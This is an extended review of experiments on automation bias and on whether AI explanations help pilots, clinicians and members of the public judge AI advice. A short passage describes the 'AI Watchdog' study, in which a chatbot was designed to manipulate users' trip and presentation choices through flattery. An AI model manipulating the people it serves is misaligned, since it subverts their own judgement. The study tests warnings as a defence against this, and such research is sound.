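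Crews told they must check averaged 0.53 fewer errors than crews told they could check. If the 96 crews were divided evenly, the uncertainty is roughly 0.9 either way, so the order might have done nothing or might have prevented more than one error per crew. Trained crews averaged 1.25 fewer errors than crews given the usual instructions, a difference well outside its margin of uncertainty. The training's advantage over the plain order to check is less certain. Skitka reports it as significant, but it is only 0.72 errors, and the spread of the scores suggests that chance could produce a gap of that size.

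"Verify" appeared beside right and wrong directives alike, so it gave the students no clue about which ones needed checking, and they could soon have learned to ignore it. The co-pilots were responsible for watching the gauges and map, but they also had to do 75 two-digit multiplication problems as a stand-in for navigation and radio work, so the experiment doesn't show what a second person with no other task would catch. Rules that order people to review an AI's output face the same difficulty as these remedies, because telling people to check doesn't ensure that they do.

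The students heard about the errors just before they flew. Skitka did not test whether this training would still help after a month of mostly correct directives.

### Do people overlook the evidence or discount it?

A student who follows a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauge, or may have seen that it disagreed and trusted the aid anyway. The flight experiments could not tell which had happened because they recorded button presses but not gaze. Skitka therefore wrote scenarios in which nobody could miss the contrary evidence, reasoning that if people still favoured the computer, they must be discounting the gauges.

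In one scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a twin-engined airliner. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student decided 18 times which engine to turn off, and each time Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were and whether an airport was nearby. Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

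The students' average score was 0.01, so as a group they had no preference for the computer. When one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it, and when the two were equally reliable, the choices split about evenly. Skitka concludes that people in the flight experiments probably hadn't checked the gauges, since people who know the gauge readings give them appropriate weight.

Despite the average, about as many students leaned towards the computer as towards the gauges, with scores clustered around +0.33 and −0.33. A student with +0.33 had followed the computer in 12 of the 18 choices. The scenarios left out much of what makes flying hard. The students had no target to track and no ten-second limit, and they read the exact reliability of both sources before every choice. People might weigh evidence fairly on paper but still disregard it when they are busy.

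Commission errors might also occur because people prefer to act when they are unsure. Nearly every wrong directive in the flight experiments had told students to do something when the gauges indicated that they should do nothing or something different. Skitka tested this explanation with two more scenarios, in which a computer reports a problem while the gauges look normal. She asked 69 students about a car whose computer reports a loss of oil pressure, and 61 students about a nuclear reactor whose computer reports overheating. For half of each group, she swapped the sources, so that the gauges showed the problem and the computer found none.

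People tended to act, whichever source indicated that they should. In the reactor scenario, students chose to shut down about 68 percent of the time when the computer recommended it and about 69 percent when the gauges indicated it. The tendency was stronger when failing to shut down might release radioactivity. Car drivers leaned towards stopping in a safe neighbourhood but showed no clear preference in a dangerous one.

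Pilots may have shut down the engine partly because they preferred to act, since ignoring a real fire could be catastrophic. They might have responded in much the same way if the false warning had come from a faulty gauge instead of the alerting system. But a preference for action doesn't explain why students with an aid missed so many events that other students caught, or why pilots with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine three times as often as pilots with a traditional one.

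Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the two ways of following a wrong message also differ morally. They define weak automation bias as following an aid without consulting readily available contrary evidence, and strong automation bias as following it despite knowing of that evidence. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence, and the strong form as handing over a judgement that the person had a duty to make. They do not count an error caused by an unreasonable workload as either form, because the person had no fair chance to check.

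Some evidence for the strong form comes from outside Skitka's scenarios. Jovchevski and colleagues cite the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The operators had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong, but still acted on its classification of the aircraft as threats. Jovchevski and colleagues also mention earlier work by Skitka's group in which the contrary information was easy to see, and people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow the computer despite it. Errors seem to come more from overlooking evidence when it takes effort to find, and more from misplaced trust when it is easy to see.

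The pilots with false memories do not clearly belong to either category. They may have scanned the displays expecting to find signs of fire, and then believed they had found some.

### Looking at the mode display

An autopilot has several modes, such as holding a set height or following a radio beam down to a runway. Modern aircraft also have an autothrottle, which adjusts the engines' thrust. Both can change mode without the pilots doing anything. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of short labels at the top of each pilot's main display, shows which modes are active. These labels are the closest thing in the cockpit to an explanation. Pilots can see from the label "IDLE", for example, that the automation is holding the engines at idle thrust, and so why the aircraft is slowing down.

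*Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State*, by Dill, Young and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment on what airline crews notice, with 11 two-pilot crews in a simulator that resembles a Boeing 787. In one scenario, the radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, failed at about 1,600 feet on the approach to landing. The automation then cut the thrust to idle, as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The only signs of the failure on the displays were a small height reading and new labels on the mode annunciator. The same kind of failure led to the crash of a Turkish Airlines flight in 2009.

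In each crew, one pilot flew the aircraft and the other monitored the instruments. Eight of the 11 flying pilots looked at the mode annunciator within five seconds of the failure. The monitoring pilots were often slower, and in five flights took more than 18 seconds. All the crews eventually disconnected the automation, which was the right response, but several took 30 to 60 seconds to do it. Some struggled with the controls in the meantime, and the aircraft's nose pitched up and down.

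In cockpit recordings, crews asked "why is it doing that?" while the answer was on the screen in front of them. In some of these flights, eye tracking showed the pilots looking at or near the new labels, but nobody mentioned the labels. In one flight, the flying pilot glanced at the annunciator early, the monitoring pilot took 35 seconds to look at it, and neither mentioned a mode change. In the steadiest flight, the monitoring pilot looked at it after two seconds and kept looking for 11 seconds.

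Dill and colleagues suggest that some pilots looked at the labels without noticing them, as people can miss a change in plain view when their attention is elsewhere. None of the 22 pilots had met this failure before, so some may instead have read "IDLE" without understanding what had caused it, and others may have noticed the labels but not said so. As with the intensive-care doctors, we can't tell from a gaze record which of these happened.

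The experiment's other scenarios gave similar results. In one, the autothrottle disconnected while the aircraft was circling in a holding pattern. The displays showed the disconnection, but the researchers had silenced the tone that normally goes with it. One crew lost 84 knots over nearly two minutes before recovering, even though the two pilots had looked at the airspeed indicator a total of 16 times, for at least a second each time. Another crew looked five times and recovered after 22 seconds, having lost less than nine knots.

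Dill and colleagues note that looking more often did not necessarily lead to faster recognition. In the five holding-pattern flights, though, crews that looked more often per minute tended to recover sooner. Five flights are too few to settle the question, and looks per minute will tend to be higher for crews that recover quickly, because the look that finally alerts a pilot raises the rate more in a short episode than in a long one.

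Where pilots look does seem to matter when the problem is familiar. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues had 19 first officers monitor a captain who was secretly part of the research team and made deliberate mistakes. In one test, he asked for the flaps to be extended further at about 190 knots, above the 170-knot limit for that setting. A first officer who moved the lever without checking the speed, instead of waiting, would exceed the limit. This would be a commission error prompted by a human colleague rather than a computer.

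Across the four problems that Zaal and colleagues analysed, first officers who succeeded appeared to spend more of their time on the display that mattered for that problem, and to shift their attention more from one problem to the next. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, and with only 19 pilots in the study, it should be tested again. They did test one prediction, from the airline's instructors, about the flight director, a set of cues on the main display that shows how to steer. The instructors expected monitoring pilots to look at the main display more when the cues were switched on, but the pilots tended to look at it less.

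### Telling pilots what is wrong or what to do

None of these experiments gave pilots a recommendation together with its reasons. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder came closer in 2001 with an experiment on aircraft icing. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or tail, and the right response depends on where it forms. Some pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, and others had a command display that showed how to respond, but either display could be wrong.

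Pilots with either display did better than pilots with neither when the information was correct. When it was wrong, the command display did more harm than the other one. Sarter and Schroeder suggest that pilots who receive only commands lose track of the problem and may follow the system blindly. Pilots who are told where the ice is must still work out a response, which gives them a chance to notice that something doesn't fit.

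The pilots with the status display had to use its information to decide, because it gave no recommendation. Pilots who receive a recommendation with reasons can follow the recommendation and ignore the reasons, as doctors can with an AI's recommended dose. The status display result therefore does not show that reasons protect people from bad advice. Nor does a status message guarantee that pilots will check it. The false fire warning was also a report of what was wrong, and virtually every pilot acted on it.

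## Doctors making diagnoses with explained AI advice

A diagnosis, unlike a sepsis dose, is right or wrong, so researchers can test whether an explanation changes a doctor's answer and whether the change is for the better. Doctors don't always ignore explanations. In several diagnostic experiments, explanations changed their answers, sometimes for the worse.

### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

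In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays online. For every image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as definitely present, maybe present or not present. The AI's suggestions were correct for 70 percent of the images. Participants saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

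Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation can be accurate even when the AI's suggestion is wrong, for example if it describes a real shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. The table gives a case from the study for each of the four combinations of correct or wrong suggestion and accurate or inaccurate explanation.

| | Mostly accurate explanation | Mostly inaccurate explanation |
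|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | *Convincing*: a correct suggestion of pneumonia, with good evidence | *Confusing*: a correct suggestion of aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), with poor evidence |
| **AI wrong** | *Misleading*: a false suggestion of bleeding in the lung, with good-looking evidence | *Revealing*: a false suggestion of a partly collapsed lung, with poor evidence that helped participants spot the error |

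Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, because explanations helped in some cases and hurt in others. In the convincing and revealing cases, participants who saw both text and a heat map were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. In the confusing and misleading cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The average therefore depends on how often good explanations accompany good advice, and the researchers had chosen the images to include explanations of every quality.

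The accuracy of an explanation can't affect someone who ignores it, so at least some participants must have used the explanations. They had unusual reasons to do so, because the researchers asked after each image how useful the explanation had been, partly to make people engage with it, and doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth. The experiment is good evidence of how explanations affect people who attend to them, but not of how often doctors on a ward do so.

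Text explanations without a heat map made people agree with the AI more often, almost regardless of the text's quality. Participants agreed with 67.3 percent of suggestions with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8 percent for the other formats. When the AI was wrong, they were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map together. They were 10.1 percent more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion with a mostly accurate text than with no explanation. Their tendency to agree helped them when the AI was right but its explanation was poor.

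Some of these differences were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The benefit of combining text with a heat map in the convincing and revealing cases remained significant.

Participants took 36.0 seconds per image with the AI's suggestion alone, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The roughly seven extra seconds when text was included suggest that people read the explanations. Time is a poor measure of influence, though, because adding a heat map to the text took only 0.3 seconds longer but changed how often participants caught the AI's errors. Participants spent no more time on inaccurate explanations than on accurate ones, so any checking they did must have been quick.

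### Did participants know what had helped them?

At the end of the experiment, participants ranked the four versions of the AI. Text, the format that led to over-reliance, came first with an average rank of 1.85, followed by text with a heat map (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heat maps alone (3.11). Participants also thought the AI with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate than the AI with text, although the two gave equally accurate advice.

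Participants' ratings of individual explanations were more informative. For each image, they rated how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right. These ratings were higher when participants answered correctly, and the link was about equally strong for every format. When participants correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated less accurate heat maps as more useful. They seem to have recognised that a map highlighting an irrelevant part of the chest can be a sign that the AI has made a mistake.

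The ratings are an imperfect measure of how much the explanations helped. Participants gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI, especially if the explanation included text, so a high rating may partly reflect agreement. They could also have rated an explanation highly when they would have been right without it. The experiment therefore supports a modest link between ratings and good decisions within each format, but the overall ranking of formats was misleading.

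### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

If an AI relies on irrelevant information, an explanation should help doctors notice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians assessed each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI and six with it. In some of those six, the advice came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive the advice with heat maps as explanations and 231 to receive the advice alone.

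Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73 percent. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with each kind of advice.

| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Most of the errors the biased model caused were diagnoses of diseases that patients did not have. The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

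University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the cases. The researchers had trained a model to predict age from X-rays but presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over received high scores. The patient in this case received a high score but did not have pneumonia. The heat map highlighted the bones of the chest and spine, which show signs of age such as low density, rather than the lungs.

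To avoid the error, a clinician would have had to:

1. look at the heat map and see that the colour was on the bones;
2. recognise that bones are not evidence of pneumonia, which is an infection of the lungs;
3. conclude that the score reflected something other than pneumonia;
4. set the score aside and judge the patient from the symptoms, the laboratory results and the lungs on the X-ray.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered the maps obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the biased predictions. Step 2 requires only elementary medical knowledge. Step 3 is harder because it requires knowing that the colours show which parts of the image affected the model's score. A clinician who thought the colours marked abnormal parts of the patient would draw a different conclusion. Age also does not appear on the map, so the clinician would have to reject the score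 without knowing what had produced it.

Step 4 can fail too. A patient may have pneumonia even if the reason given for suspecting it is bad, and a clinician who has just seen a high score may struggle to disregard the score. Even clinicians who completed all four steps would only get back to the accuracy they had without the AI.

### Three ways to miss the error

The clinicians' diagnoses don't show which step went wrong. Some clinicians may not have looked at the heat map, and others may not have understood that coloured bones were a warning. Others may have found the heat map persuasive, since a coloured X-ray can give the impression that the AI has examined the patient closely. The cause matters because a more prominent display could help clinicians who don't look, but could further mislead those whom a poor explanation persuades.

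Gaze recordings are the most direct evidence of whether doctors look at AI explanations. In the sepsis simulation, Nagendran and colleagues found that they did. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the gaze of 76 dermatologists as they judged whether 16 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. In the first round, the dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis. In the second, they judged the same images, but the AI also gave a written list of suspicious or reassuring features and outlined them on the image. Those who took part online waited at least two weeks between rounds and did not know that the images were the same.

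Average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because the explanations always came in the second round, practice could account for some of the gain.

When dermatologists agreed with the AI, they made an average of 14.2 fixations per image without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, they made 19.6 without explanations and 22.7 with them. An average fixation lasted 309 milliseconds, so explanations added only about a second of looking. The counts include everything the dermatologists looked at for each image, so they don't show how much attention the explanations received. Disagreement added a similar number of fixations with and without explanations, which suggests that most of the extra looking during disagreement was not a search for the AI's reasons.

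Doctors may look at an explanation without understanding it. To detect this, researchers would need to record that a doctor looked at the explanation and then test what she took it to mean. None of these diagnostic experiments did both. Jabbour suspects that understanding was a problem in her trial, since a clinician has to understand what a heat map shows before she can use it to spot an error.

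A small effect on accuracy doesn't show whether doctors ignored an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with an AI's predictions and to 88.5 percent when heat maps were added, but the second increase was not significant. The neurosurgeons may have skipped the maps or misunderstood them, or the maps may have added little useful information.

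The clearest evidence that a poor explanation can persuade people comes from people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

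| Format | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when it was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped the most when the AI was right and hurt the most when it was wrong. They produced the biggest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, but mainly because the AI was right five times out of six. If the figures in the table held for a less accurate AI, written explanations would do worse than predictions alone once the AI was right less than about 58 percent of the time. However, people might defer less to an AI that made that many mistakes.

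People seem to have followed text explanations even when the text was poor. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they did better with text than with poor heat maps or poorly chosen similar images. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The misleading explanations rarely contained anything made up. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma. Its explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a standard warning sign of melanoma but can also be true of a benign mole. A reader who didn't know how common such features are in harmless moles might check the claim against the photograph, find it accurate, and become more confident in the wrong answer.

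### Does medical training protect doctors?

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their first answer was correct 11.5 percent of the time without AI and about 33 percent of the time with it. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it, and the researchers conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

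The accuracy figures only weakly support that conclusion. Physicians who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would be completely swayed by the advice, but her score would not change.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that a higher proportion of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. This definition also covers people who ignore the AI but can't diagnose the images it gets wrong. Students know less dermatology, so more of them would fall into this group even if they were no more inclined to follow the AI. Training probably does help people resist bad explanations, but comparing each person's wrong answers with the AI's would be a better test.

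Written explanations improved the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points and the prediction alone improved it by 25.8, but the difference between the two was not significant. The explanations may also have helped physicians judge when they were right. Their confidence correlated moderately with their accuracy (0.49) when they had explanations, but hardly at all (0.08) when they had no AI. A doctor who knows she may be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague, so this could be valuable even if her first diagnosis is no better.

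The timing of the advice may also matter. More physicians were classed as deferential when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, and the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among those who received written explanations. Final accuracy did not depend on the timing.

Specialists may gain more from advice with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with CT or MRI scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 as either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given the step-by-step version were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more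 than those given the single diagnosis and 9.7 points more than those given the list.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when the model was right. But GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned in steps, in 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. One extra correct answer adds five percentage points to the accuracy of a radiologist who follows it, which could account for much of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage. That group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. When they kept only the cases in which every format was right or every format was wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this also removed many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

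Radiologists' responses to errors don't clearly support the researchers' account either. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and between 25 and 31 percent of the time with the single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning looks protective only compared with the list, whose wrong first choice they followed at least 63 percent of the time. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained errors, they followed the diagnosis 94 percent of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was correct. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them but already known the right diagnosis.

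The radiologists rated the three kinds of advice about equally helpful, even though the ones who received step-by-step reasoning made considerably more correct diagnoses. A hospital relying on these ratings would have had no reason to choose the format with the best results.

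## Laboratory teams: preferred explanations and better decisions

Laboratory researchers have also compared ratings with decisions among members of the public, whom they can recruit online by the hundred.

In the standard experiment, participants judge a series of cases whose answers the researchers already know. Some work alone, some see an AI's recommendation, and some see the recommendation with an explanation. Afterwards, those who saw recommendations rate how much the AI helped.

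In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) used this design with 300 people, who guessed either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant had reoffended within two years. The AI's predictions made people more accurate about income but not about reoffending. Adding if-then rules as explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on either task, though with 50 people per group the experiment could have missed a small effect. Only 14 of the 200 people who had the AI's help were more accurate than the AI.

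Many early experiments had similar results, but they are hard to interpret because when an AI is much more accurate than people, anything that persuades people to follow it more often will improve their decisions, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad.

### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. A person and an AI can then do better together than either alone, if the person catches some of the AI's mistakes. About 100 people in each group either judged whether 50 reviews (of beer or of books) were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions like those on American law school admission tests. People who judged reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90 percent right, which they could not do by copying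 the AI, because it was right only 84 percent of the time.

One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, such as 62.7 percent. Other groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- the words or arguments that supported the AI's answer;
- the words or arguments for its two likeliest answers;
- an "adaptive" explanation, which supported only the AI's answer when the AI was confident and gave both sides when it was not.

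Software picked out the words for some groups. For others, one researcher chose the most convincing phrases by hand, to see whether better explanations would help more. The explanations of law-school questions were all short arguments that the researchers adapted from a preparation book or wrote themselves.

On beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time alone and 89 percent when they saw the AI's recommendations and confidence. The AI alone was right 84 percent of the time. On book reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by only 2.2 percent in relative terms, partly because it tended to get the same reviews wrong as they did. On the law-school questions, the AI alone scored 65 percent and people in a pilot study scored 67 percent, but the AI's help raised people's accuracy by a fifth.

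No explanation made people significantly more accurate than the AI's confidence alone did. On beer reviews, people who also saw the words behind the AI's answer were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for people who saw only its confidence. The spread of scores makes a true gain of more than about one point unlikely. The explanations seem to have had opposing effects that cancelled out. People with this kind of explanation did better when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and law-school questions they did worse when it was wrong. On book reviews they did better even when it was wrong, perhaps because they could easily spot its mistakes there and learned to be careful.

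Adaptive explanations led people to agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But 18 of the AI's 25 low-confidence recommendations on each set of reviews were right, so people who became more suspicious also risked rejecting good advice.

The hand-made adaptive explanations were nevertheless popular. The table shows the percentage of participants who said that the AI's assistance had helped them.

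| Task | Confidence alone | Confidence and hand-made adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 57 | 70 |
| Book reviews | 49 | 65 |
| Law-school questions | 45 | 63 |

Bansal and colleagues had not planned to compare these ratings and did not test the differences for significance. With about 100 people per group, chance could produce a gap of roughly 13 points, so the beer-review gap is borderline. The other two gaps are larger and in the same direction. On the law-school questions, the two groups in the table were almost equally accurate.

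The higher ratings may be justified, because an explanation can help someone finish sooner. Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27 percent on beer reviews and 32 percent on book reviews said the highlighted words let them read faster. Few said they had used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. The researchers did not analyse speed or track gaze, so they measured how the explanations affected accuracy but not how often people consulted them.

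### Predicting the AI or making the decision

Researchers can also test an explanation by asking people to predict the AI's output from it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices. This is called a proxy task because it stands in for the decision the AI is supposed to support. It can show whether people understand the AI, but it also makes them study the explanation, which they might not do when making their own decision.

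*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with the corresponding decision task. Both used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal exceeded a given percentage of fat. The AI misjudged a quarter of the meals. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer after being told the true one. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received AI recommendations with explanations.

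Participants saw two kinds of explanation: four photographs of meals that the AI considered similar, and a list of the ingredients it had recognised. The photographs could make a mistake obvious. For instance, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, people could see that the "similar" meals were nothing like the one in front of them.

| Percentage of participants or answers | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
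|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred this explanation | 62 | 38 |
| Proxy task: predicted the AI correctly | 64 | 64 |
| Decision task: preferred this explanation | 37 | 63 |
| Decision task: decided correctly when the AI was right | 78 | 81 |
| Decision task: decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63 | 48 |

A designer would have chosen the similar meals based on the proxy task, but the ingredient list after asking people who had made real decisions. Yet people with the list were much worse at deciding correctly when the AI was wrong. But the list was not clearly worse overall, since the AI was usually right and total accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

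Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the list took more thought, so people disliked it when they had to study it and skipped it when they could just accept the recommendation. The study did not record where people looked, so this remains a guess.

The same experiment also offers evidence for explanations. People who had them were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for people who saw only recommendations. Only 19 people were in the group without explanations, and the analysis treated each person's answers as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. However, the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

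They also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the decisions. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may make people pay more attention to an explanation. The two clinicians in Pavia who thought aloud for Bergomi and colleagues may therefore have spent longer on the explanations than they would have on a normal shift.

### Making people think before they accept advice

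If people skip explanations because they can accept the advice without them, a designer might make quick acceptance harder. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by showing how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

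In the plain designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence. The researchers compared these with three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. In one, people decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

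| Percentage of answers | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64 | 48 |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than they would have without it. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, with accuracy falling from about 72 to 67 percent based on the figures in the table. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, the reduction in over-reliance was small and not significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works best.

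People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they also trusted and preferred the forcing designs less, but not significantly. These differences were clear only among the half of participants who most enjoyed effortful thinking, even though the designs cut that group's acceptance of wrong ingredients from 77 to 57 percent.

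Everyone who had the AI also had explanations, so the improvement may not have come from reading them. Someone who has already identified the rice as the main source of carbohydrate can reject a suggestion to replace the carrots without looking at the explanation, like the intensive-care doctors who chose a dose first.

Later work gives a reason not to assume that forcing people to think always helps. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices, for example through flattery. Without protection, they went along with the manipulation 71.7 percent of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 percent, but people who also had to write a response to the warning did not resist detectably more than people without protection. Each group had only 30 people, and resisting manipulation is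 not the same as spotting an unintentional error.

Another approach is to leave part of the explanation for people to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations with 264 people who looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance, but according to *AI Watchdog*, complete explanations reduced it more.

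Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, take the idea of deciding first further, by never showing people the advice. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. If *p* is the accuracy of each person and *a* that of the AI, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of this arrangement is

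*pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*ap*.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If *p* and *a* are both 80 percent, the result is 89.6 percent. In practice, people and AIs often find the same cases hard, so the gain will usually be smaller.

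Berger and colleagues calculated how this arrangement would have performed on ten existing datasets, including the beer and book reviews. On average it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice, though on beer reviews the difference was only 0.3 points. It did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with people whose AI advice came with explanations. It did worse in three, all from an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people alone were barely better than chance. The drawback is that it would have required a second person in roughly 20 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

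The analysis also suggests that over-reliance was not the main problem in these datasets. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. A design that makes people more resistant to advice would prevent some errors but could also lead them to reject more good advice. Explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

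### Newer tests of explained advice

Bansal and colleagues used a much weaker language model than today's, and their explanations for the reviews were only highlighted words. Newer experiments have tested explanations in full sentences, and some have found a benefit. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People rejected wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the drop were real, explanations would improve accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about a third of the time. But explanations may only have made people more willing to agree with the AI, and the researchers warn against concluding that people became better at recognising correct advice.

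*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that explanations helped people reject wrong advice without any forcing design, and that making the advice easier to check should reduce over-reliance further.

Other recent results are closer to those of 2021. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles, answering once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. This order separates the explanation's influence from the prediction's. After the explanation, accuracy stayed at 33.67 percent when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.81 to 62.04 percent when it was right. The sample was small, and people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given.

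More persuasive explanations don't seem to improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who also read neutral explanations, but lower among those who read explanations that a language model had written to be persuasive. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

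*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) comes closest to showing people valuing explanations that have little effect on their decisions. Participants welcomed the explanations in interviews, and eye tracking showed that they looked at them. But they accepted no more of the AI's suggestions than they did without explanations, and were no more confident in their decisions. They also spent less of their attention on the shift plan itself, so the explanations may have replaced some of their own checking.

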